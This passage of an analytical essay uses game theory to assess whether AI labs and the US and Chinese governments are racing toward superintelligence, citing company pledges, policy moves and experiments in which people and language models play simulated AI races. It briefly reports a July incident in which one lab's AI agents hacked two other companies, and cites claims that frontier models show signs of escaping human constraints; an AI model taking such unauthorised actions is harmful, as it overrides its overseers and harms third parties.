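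He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it describes a harmony game. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in June that stopping alone would accomplish little.

In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In November he made the company's most specific proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to go below a common limit until they understood their models better. But Pachocki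 did not propose a figure or a date for the first limit, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company can safely endorse a limit without a number in any of the games, including deadlock.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover support limits on pre-training perplexity in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but warn that developers could game them. That risk is greater in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by finding a loophole, than in an assurance game, where companies want to hold back together and so have little reason to look for one.

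The companies also have to agree on a measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. Each company may prefer the proposal that disadvantages it least, so they could fail to agree even if they all wanted restraint.

### What they did

Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. No regulator had to order the pause, but it is weak evidence of an assurance game. A company whose agents have just hacked two other companies has good reason to stop and investigate regardless of what its competitors do, so during the emergency it may be in a harmony game instead.

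The pause didn't lead to a lasting slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's September essay. On the day of the essay, it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Neither company seems to have thought it was better to slow down substantially on its own. That counts against harmony, but we would expect it in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

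Six AI companies signed a White House accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies could comply with it and still race, so compliance would not show that they preferred restraint.

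Some of the companies' actions had drawbacks for them. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with the evaluators by November. A company planning to race in secret would have reason to keep such people out. But the evaluators check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, so they can hardly verify restraint that the company has not promised. OpenAI published its perplexity scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. These steps make a later slowdown easier to verify. They are better evidence against deadlock than against a prisoner's dilemma, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want an agreement they can check.

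The nearest thing to a company voluntarily putting itself at a disadvantage by slowing down came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

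*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much delay these measures would cause. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their estimates aren't independent.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
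|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, but even a week would be far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting periods gain less time than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

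A gesture that sacrifices little progress is weaker evidence of an assurance game than one that sacrifices a lot. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks the two main games are equally likely. A leader in an assurance game would announce a delay like Anthropic's 60% of the time, and a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would do so 30% of the time for the good publicity. The announcement then raises the probability of an assurance game from 50% to 67%. If the delay instead set the leader back a full six weeks, a leader in an assurance game might accept it 40% of the time and a leader in a prisoner's dilemma only 5%. Accepting it would then raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

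Anthropic's choice when the delay ends will help show which game it is in only if its rivals have visibly slowed down in the meantime. If they haven't, it would resume in either game. If they have, resuming to pull further ahead would point to a prisoner's dilemma, while voluntarily extending the delay alongside them would point to an assurance game.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies include conditions about what rivals do. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against dangerous capabilities, to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have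 to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made the largest change. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

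These clauses, which let a company drop its restraint if a rival does, are evidence against harmony but don't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Dropping restraint because a rival has dropped it is the best reply in an assurance game, and it is also how a tit-for-tat player behaves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player in a single prisoner's dilemma races whether or not its rivals do, so it would need such a condition only as an excuse. A company that used its clause while its rivals were still keeping their safeguards would give much stronger evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

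In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader holds back when it is far enough ahead but races when its rivals are close. Anthropic's remaining promise resembles this behaviour, and the November delay fits the same pattern. In September, Karpf had described Anthropic as winning the AI race, and the company's next AI model would have extended its lead.

By the autumn, Altman was saying that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, Stanciuc reports. That principle conflicts with the clause OpenAI adopted in 2025. If OpenAI refused to use the clause after a rival released a dangerous system, it would show that it meant what Altman said.

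### Other explanations

A company may call for a slowdown without being in an assurance game. The conduct to look for differs from one explanation to another:

| Explanation | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Assurance game | Hold back once it can see its rivals doing so, even where no law requires it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Support a binding rule, but race if its rivals slow down before the rule takes effect |
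| Deadlock | Praise restraint in general, but oppose any limit strict enough to slow it down |
| Regulatory capture | Seek rules that burden smaller rivals and protect it from lawsuits and stricter laws |
| Protecting a lead | Support limits while it is ahead, and abandon them once a rival overtakes it |

Amodei's call for legislation could fit either game. A company may want binding rules because restraint needs enforcement, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it fears being the only one to hold back, as in an assurance game, especially if it has several rivals. Telling these motives apart would require offering the company reliable proof of its rivals' restraint, but no penalties for failing to hold back. Such proof could replace the law only in an assurance game.

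Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". On this view, the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Parts of the plan don't fit that motive. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. A waiting period would also restrict the company with the strongest model most. But audits and evaluators may cost a small developer more in proportion to its income, so the rules could protect the leading companies even if that was not their purpose.

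A leader might support a slowdown simply to preserve its lead. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quoted in June, proposed that the lab with the best model should give everyone else access to it but not use it for its own frontier research. Howard complained that Anthropic had done the opposite. Its 14-day wait is a small step towards the restriction he proposed, though Anthropic can use the model as before once the wait ends.

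Wanting to protect a lead doesn't rule out an assurance game, however, because payoffs include selfish gains. Take the RAND example in which first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a race lowers both players' payoffs by 1. Suppose the leader finishes first 90% of the time if both choose the same pace. It then expects 9.2 if both hold back. If it races alone, it is certain to finish first but gets only 9, so it prefers joint restraint, as in an assurance game. The laggard expects 2.8 under joint restraint. If racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, it would expect 3.4 by doing so, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. The leader's offer to hold back would be sincere, but the laggard would still have reason to refuse it.

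If Karpf was right about who was winning, neither Altman nor Musk had a lead to protect by supporting a slowdown. But a company that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour a slowdown, particularly one that mostly restrains the leader. A better test would be whether each company still supports the same limit after their ranking changes.

Investors can affect both a company's motives for calling for a slowdown and its payoff from slowing down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a pause option only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Warnings about AI's growing power could help to attract investors. But shareholders may punish a company that gives up revenue while its rivals do not, which would make slowing down alone more costly.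 A company engaged only in cheap talk would not need to tell investors, before selling them shares, that it might slow down and what this could cost them.

Restraint can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that when people who join Anthropic tell other companies which of its safety practices attracted them, those companies become much more interested in the same practices. If so, better recruiting offsets part of what a company sacrifices by adopting some precautions. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Recruits may prefer a company that develops AI carefully, but this isn't evidence that they would prefer one that falls behind.

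Deadlock is harder to rule out than the companies' statements suggest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about their own profits can prefer a joint race even when it is very dangerous for everyone else. Mowshowitz likewise argues that liability is vital but can't ensure safety by itself, because "the incentives do not line up". A company in deadlock would have reason to oppose any limit that it expected to slow it down much. Amodei has proposed a specific limit, a waiting period, but Lifland estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. Supporting a law that delayed such research by a year or two would be much stronger evidence that a company preferred joint restraint to a joint race.

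## What the United States and China appear to want

Governments can restrain AI companies or push them to go faster, so the pace of AI also depends on which game governments think they are in. Neither the United States nor China has said whether it would hold back if it were sure the other was holding back. Most of their statements are about a rival that keeps going, so they are evidence about fear (P−S) but not about greed (T−R).

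### What Washington says and does

In November 2026 the website carrying the White House release *ICYMI* (2026) listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. SI stands for super intelligence, but the administration uses the term for AI in general, so the slogan doesn't show that the administration is aiming for systems far more capable than people.

Trump has been blunter; Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that when he was asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House,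 said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The White House's September accord with six AI companies also left them to regulate themselves.

The administration is also talking to China. At a Washington summit in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

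The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that while there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, but Xi called for safety coordination and human control. Bessent then announced that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump said that they would "do some joint guardrails", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found little to report beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

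None of these steps requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Determined rivals can also want an alert channel, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. The agreement on military decisions limits how the two countries use AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

Chip controls do real harm, but mostly to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Such controls would make sense both for a government that wants dominance and for one that only fears falling behind. Bessent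 gave a defensive reason, calling the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The United States hasn't consistently acted like a country trying hard to win. Rendall and colleagues, writing before the November restrictions, cited the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China at all. They also noted that job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees working on AI.

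### What Beijing says and does

The starkest official Chinese warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

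Earlier official texts had also discussed advanced AI and its risks. In January, 人民日报's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In September, China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework, which lists loss of control and malicious use as risks.

Chinese officials have other worries as well. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed the September alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering" and has a more immediate fear, that people will use AI to tear society apart. That fear would give Beijing good reason to regulate AI at home but much less reason to join a pause, because a rival's restraint would do little to protect China's social order.

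China's international proposals are more ambitious than America's. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan says a lot about helping developing countries use AI, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may be. A country that is behind and wants more say over the rules could make these proposals whichever of the games it was in.

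China's domestic targets mostly concern the use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A country can meet those targets without being first to build anything. But a 2017 national plan calls for China to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two aims overlap because good products depend on good models.

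Some Chinese companies are more openly interested in the frontier. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond that level.

Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200s that China is allowed to buy, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips. A country sprinting for superintelligence would presumably buy every chip it could, so the low orders are evidence against a sprint. They are not evidence that China lacks ambition, since a country preparing for a long competition might accept a delay now to stop depending on its rival.

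### Three ways to read the record

Both governments might hold back if each were sure the other would. Both have publicly acknowledged shared dangers, and they are discussing how to test models. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese news site The Paper in *If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?* (2026) that if one side refuses to be bound, others will have little reason to slow down alone. That would be true in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, and neither government has yet given up anything that would help show which game they are in.

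Alternatively, at least one government may want to win outright. The best evidence comes from the United States. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and his administration has spoken of "global AI dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Wanting to stay ahead is still compatible with an assurance game, since the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly so that it could later give up some of its lead to work on safety. Someone with that view would refuse a joint pause now but might welcome one later. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack before then and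 that the United States would actually use its lead for safety.

The third possibility is that the two countries are not in the same race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

Even then, one country can draw the other into a race. In the RAND model, racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Suppose the United States thinks second place would be a disaster, so being first is worth 20 more to it than being second, while China expects to catch up and adopt the technology anyway, so for China the difference is only 4. The added danger from a race lowers each country's payoff by 2.

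| | Expected gain from racing | Cost of the added danger | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| China | 0.8 | 2 | Assurance game |

China would hold back if it were at least 40% sure that the United States would. But the United States races whatever China does, so China loses 2 either way and gains 0.8 by racing too. American officials who saw China racing might conclude that it had been racing all along.

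The public evidence on China best fits this third reading, though less well than it did a year ago, because Chinese companies now talk about self-improving AI. That evidence also fits a secret project, which would leave few traces. The evidence on the United States clearly shows that it wants to lead, but not what it would do if China stopped.

The *Qiushi* essay doesn't settle the matter either. A government that comes to believe in an intelligence explosion has more reason to fear disaster, but also to think that whoever controls the resulting AI will dominate. Whether the essay moves China's leaders towards restraint depends on which conclusion they draw from it.

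### What each government thinks of the other

Even if both governments would hold back when assured, each could still race because it misread the other, as Plous thought the superpowers did.

The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay shows how this can happen. The essay proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry treated the plan as a Cold War script. This reaction is reasonable from Beijing's position, because the plan asked China to accept restraint eventually and to fall further behind in the meantime.

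Experts quoted by Qi in the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, went further, saying that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Anyone who believes this would interpret an American offer of restraint the same way as a refusal, and so would learn nothing from it. The experts don't speak for the government, but if its leaders agree with them, words alone cannot give China the confidence it would need to hold back. An American official who dismisses all Chinese safety documents as propaganda likewise learns nothing from them.

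Chip controls make the problem worse. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the two countries' improved relations. A measure that Washington considers a precaution can look to Beijing like an attempt to win, which is Jervis's security dilemma. The controls may still be worthwhile, since they can lengthen the lead that allows the United States to slow down safely.

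### How talk of a race can start one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. The insecurity this creates can make it harder for researchers and governments to discuss shared risks. It can also persuade people to start racing, which gives them a reason to neglect safety.

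The RAND example shows how this could work. With a shared cost of 2, and being first worth 8 more than being second, each country has to be 80% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Suppose each sees a 10% chance that the other is determined to win. Each can then be up to 90% sure that the other will hold back, so joint restraint is possible. Now suppose American politicians, speaking mainly to voters, talk so much about winning that China's estimate rises to 25%. China can then be at most 75% sure, so it races. If the United States understands this, it races too. The speeches have changed China's belief about the United States without changing either country's payoffs, but the resulting race will seem to confirm what both sides feared.

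In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and a commercial interest in policies that favour speed. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some of those promoting the story may sincerely believe that China is racing.

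This is good evidence about who tells the story, but weaker evidence about its effects. To show that the rhetoric caused racing, one would need to find decisions that Chinese leaders would not have made without it. China's push to make its own chips is a possible example, but it began before 2018, and export controls have probably encouraged it more than speeches have. The clearest effects so far may be in the United States, where politicians use the race with China as a reason not to regulate. Rendall and colleagues warn only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

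The story can also be partly true. If a rival really is racing, keeping quiet won't stop it, and a government that refuses to consider the possibility may end up holding back alone.

### What would change a fair reader's mind

Further speeches will not help much. These actions would:

| Action | What it would suggest | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A government lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres | It prefers joint restraint to a joint race | A country in a prisoner's dilemma also wants an agreement it can check |
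| The United States delays a major training run while it is ahead, and extends the delay when China slows down | It would hold back if assured | It might have stopped for reasons of its own, such as an accident |
| China gets plenty of advanced chips and still uses most of them for ordinary services | The countries are not in the same race | A small share of the chips could support a secret project |
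| A government takes chips and researchers from ordinary uses for a secret crash programme | It is racing for the frontier | It may be responding to a rival that it believes is racing |

Restraint by the country that is ahead would be especially informative, because that country could have gone faster. If China trains fewer large models, by contrast, it may be because it lacks the chips. Whether a government accepts inspection matters less than how it responds to the results. If inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, and the United States kept going even though it was in no danger of being overtaken, the United States would appear to have the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

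A crash AI programme in China would be strong evidence against the view that the two countries want different things. It would not show that China had always wanted to win, especially if the United States had started its own programme first. To judge that, an analyst would need to know whether China had offered to stop if the United States did too, and whether anyone had accepted.

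## What people and AI models do in simulated AI races

The public record doesn't settle whether AI developers and governments would race against a rival that was holding back. Experiments can't settle it either, because the researchers set the payoffs. But experiments can show how people behave in a known game, and whether an observer could identify the game from their choices alone.

### A deadlock in every round

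Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people run rival companies in an online technology race. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development (holding back), which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development (racing), which moved it 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier choices and positions. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

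In each round, a player earned 2.4 points for racing alone, 2 if both raced, 1 if both held back and 0.6 for holding back alone. Each point was worth 2 pence. The player ahead at the end won another 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied. But a winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, a risk that losers didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had raced, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had raced in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

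Taken alone, the round payoffs are a deadlock, with 2 points each for a joint race and only 1 each for joint restraint.

The prize and the risk change this. Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. Two players who always hold back each expect 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. Two who always race each expect 50 + 18 = 68 points, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. So both do better by holding back if the maximum risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. The table gives the payoffs for the three groups and for a risk of 30%, which the experiment didn't include.

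| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is below about 51%, an assurance game between about 51% and about 92%, and harmony above that. The required confidence p* is 68% in the 60% group and 3% in the 90% group.

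An analyst who looked at only one round would conclude that no agreement could help these players. In the 60% group, that analyst would advise them to accept 27 points each when they could have had 59. Judging an AI race by quarterly profits could lead to the same mistake if the profits arrive every quarter and the danger builds up until the end.

The table leaves out players who change course during the race. Against a rival that always holds back, a player can race once, hold back from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player faces a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for holding back throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added tit-for-tat and a version of it that starts by racing. Among the resulting four strategies, the only equilibrium at 90% is for both players to play tit-for-tat, so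 neither ever races. At 60%, the only equilibrium outcome is a joint race, although both players would prefer joint restraint. The 60% group was therefore in a deadlock if we consider a single round, an assurance game if players follow fixed plans, and something much like a prisoner's dilemma if they can respond to each other.

### What the players did

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players raced about 56% of the time from the second round on, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, had no detectable effect on how often that player raced. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would hold back more at the higher maximum risk and that appetite for risk would influence how often they raced.

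The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which raced 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other. The new group also came from a different mix of countries. So someone who saw only how often each group raced would have had little chance of telling which group was in a deadlock and which would have gained from joint restraint.

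After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would race were more than twice as high if the rival had raced in the previous round. This was not surprising, since people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also often copy their partners. But one player's racing may not have caused the other's. The association was weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance, in a model that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to race than others.

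The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had held back in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of racing by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Adding up the published coefficients gives an effect close to zero if only the rival had raced in the previous round, and an effect in the opposite direction if the player had raced. It is plausible that players who are behind are more tempted to race, and Roussel and colleagues derived this from payoffs, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

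The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas coming second would not protect anyone from a global AI catastrophe. In the 90% group, a player who stayed half a step behind a constant racer could expect about 17 points, compared with 7 for racing all the way to a tie. If either player's setback ruined both, and the two setbacks were independent, then with fixed plans and a maximum risk of 60%, P would fall from 27.2 to 10.9 and S from 5.4 to 2.2. This would lower the required confidence from 68% to 46%, so in that respect the experiment made restraint harder than a shared danger would. The players were also individuals competing for a £2 prize, who could not talk to each other, negotiate or consult anyone.

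### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the same race, with copies of each model playing each other. Over the first five rounds, people raced 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano raced 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

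The models were more extreme than people mainly in how little their play varied. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano varied more and had almost the same average as people, but it seems to have followed a different rule. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

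Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk much more sharply than people did. It raced in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. In both cases, that choice gives a pair the higher joint payoff in the table above. GPT-5-nano raced 12% to 15% of the time at every level of risk, so it rarely raced even in the deadlock, where both copies would have earned more by racing.

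A language model's choices in these races may be weak evidence of its attitude to risk, so GPT-5-nano's choices may not mean that it is cautious. Telling models that their company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very averse to them, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also misunderstand the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

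### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model raced steadily more as companies joined. GPT-5.4-nano raced far more often here than in the two-company race, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-company version. They warn against attributing the results to group size alone. Adding companies also changes the prompt and the payoffs.

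Adding companies can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gets a smaller share of the prize when all hold back, while a company that races alone still wins all 100 points. Under the rules that Pham and colleagues used, and with fixed plans, holding back is the best reply to everyone else holding back only when the maximum risk exceeds about 51% with two companies, 69% with three and 83% with five. At a maximum risk of 60%, two companies are therefore in an assurance game, but three, four or five are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a model raced more in the larger groups, it could be responding to that change rather than to doubts about a larger number of rivals.

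These races also show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. When the prompt did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano raced 20% of the time if it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% if it was last. With a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for the company in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because racing puts a company in the lead, so the leaders include more of the habitual racers. The same problem affects the human data.

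### The same danger written as different games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios, each of which fits one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The scenarios describe the outcomes in words, without numbers. Each model advised both sides separately, and the researchers counted how often it recommended the choices that were best for the two sides together. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, that means both sides hold back.

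| Model | Both hold back in the prisoner's dilemma | Both hold back in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

On average, models held back only slightly more in the stag hunts (assurance games) than in the prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as theory predicts for a player that cares only about its own payoff and trusts its rival. But five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, reached joint restraint more often in the prisoner's dilemmas, where racing is the dominant strategy, than in the stag hunts. They may have been weighing harm to others, which a self-interested player's payoffs leave out. The different stories used to present the games may also have made different choices sound responsible.

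The wording affected what the models chose. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose to race about 91% of the time. Adding numbers to the stories in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken reduced the share of jointly best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points. A government that asked a language model whether to join a pause could therefore get different answers depending on the model and on whether it described the situation as a story or a payoff table.

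The scores may not apply to newer models, and providers withdrew two of the 15 models tested before Cobben and colleagues could repeat the tests. Each scenario involved a single decision, so no model could respond to what its rival had done.

Cobben and colleagues' method of building their scenarios may be more useful for diagnosing a real race than the scores are. They started from a public catalogue of AI risks and asked GPT-5.1 which of the six games could plausibly describe each one. It matched the 604 risks that involved several parties making strategic choices to an average of three games each. They had told it to be generous, so the figure is probably high. Still, a description of a danger usually leaves out how much each party would gain by racing alone, so the same description can become a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on what the writer assumes about that gain.

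### Agreements and cheating in Intelligence Rising

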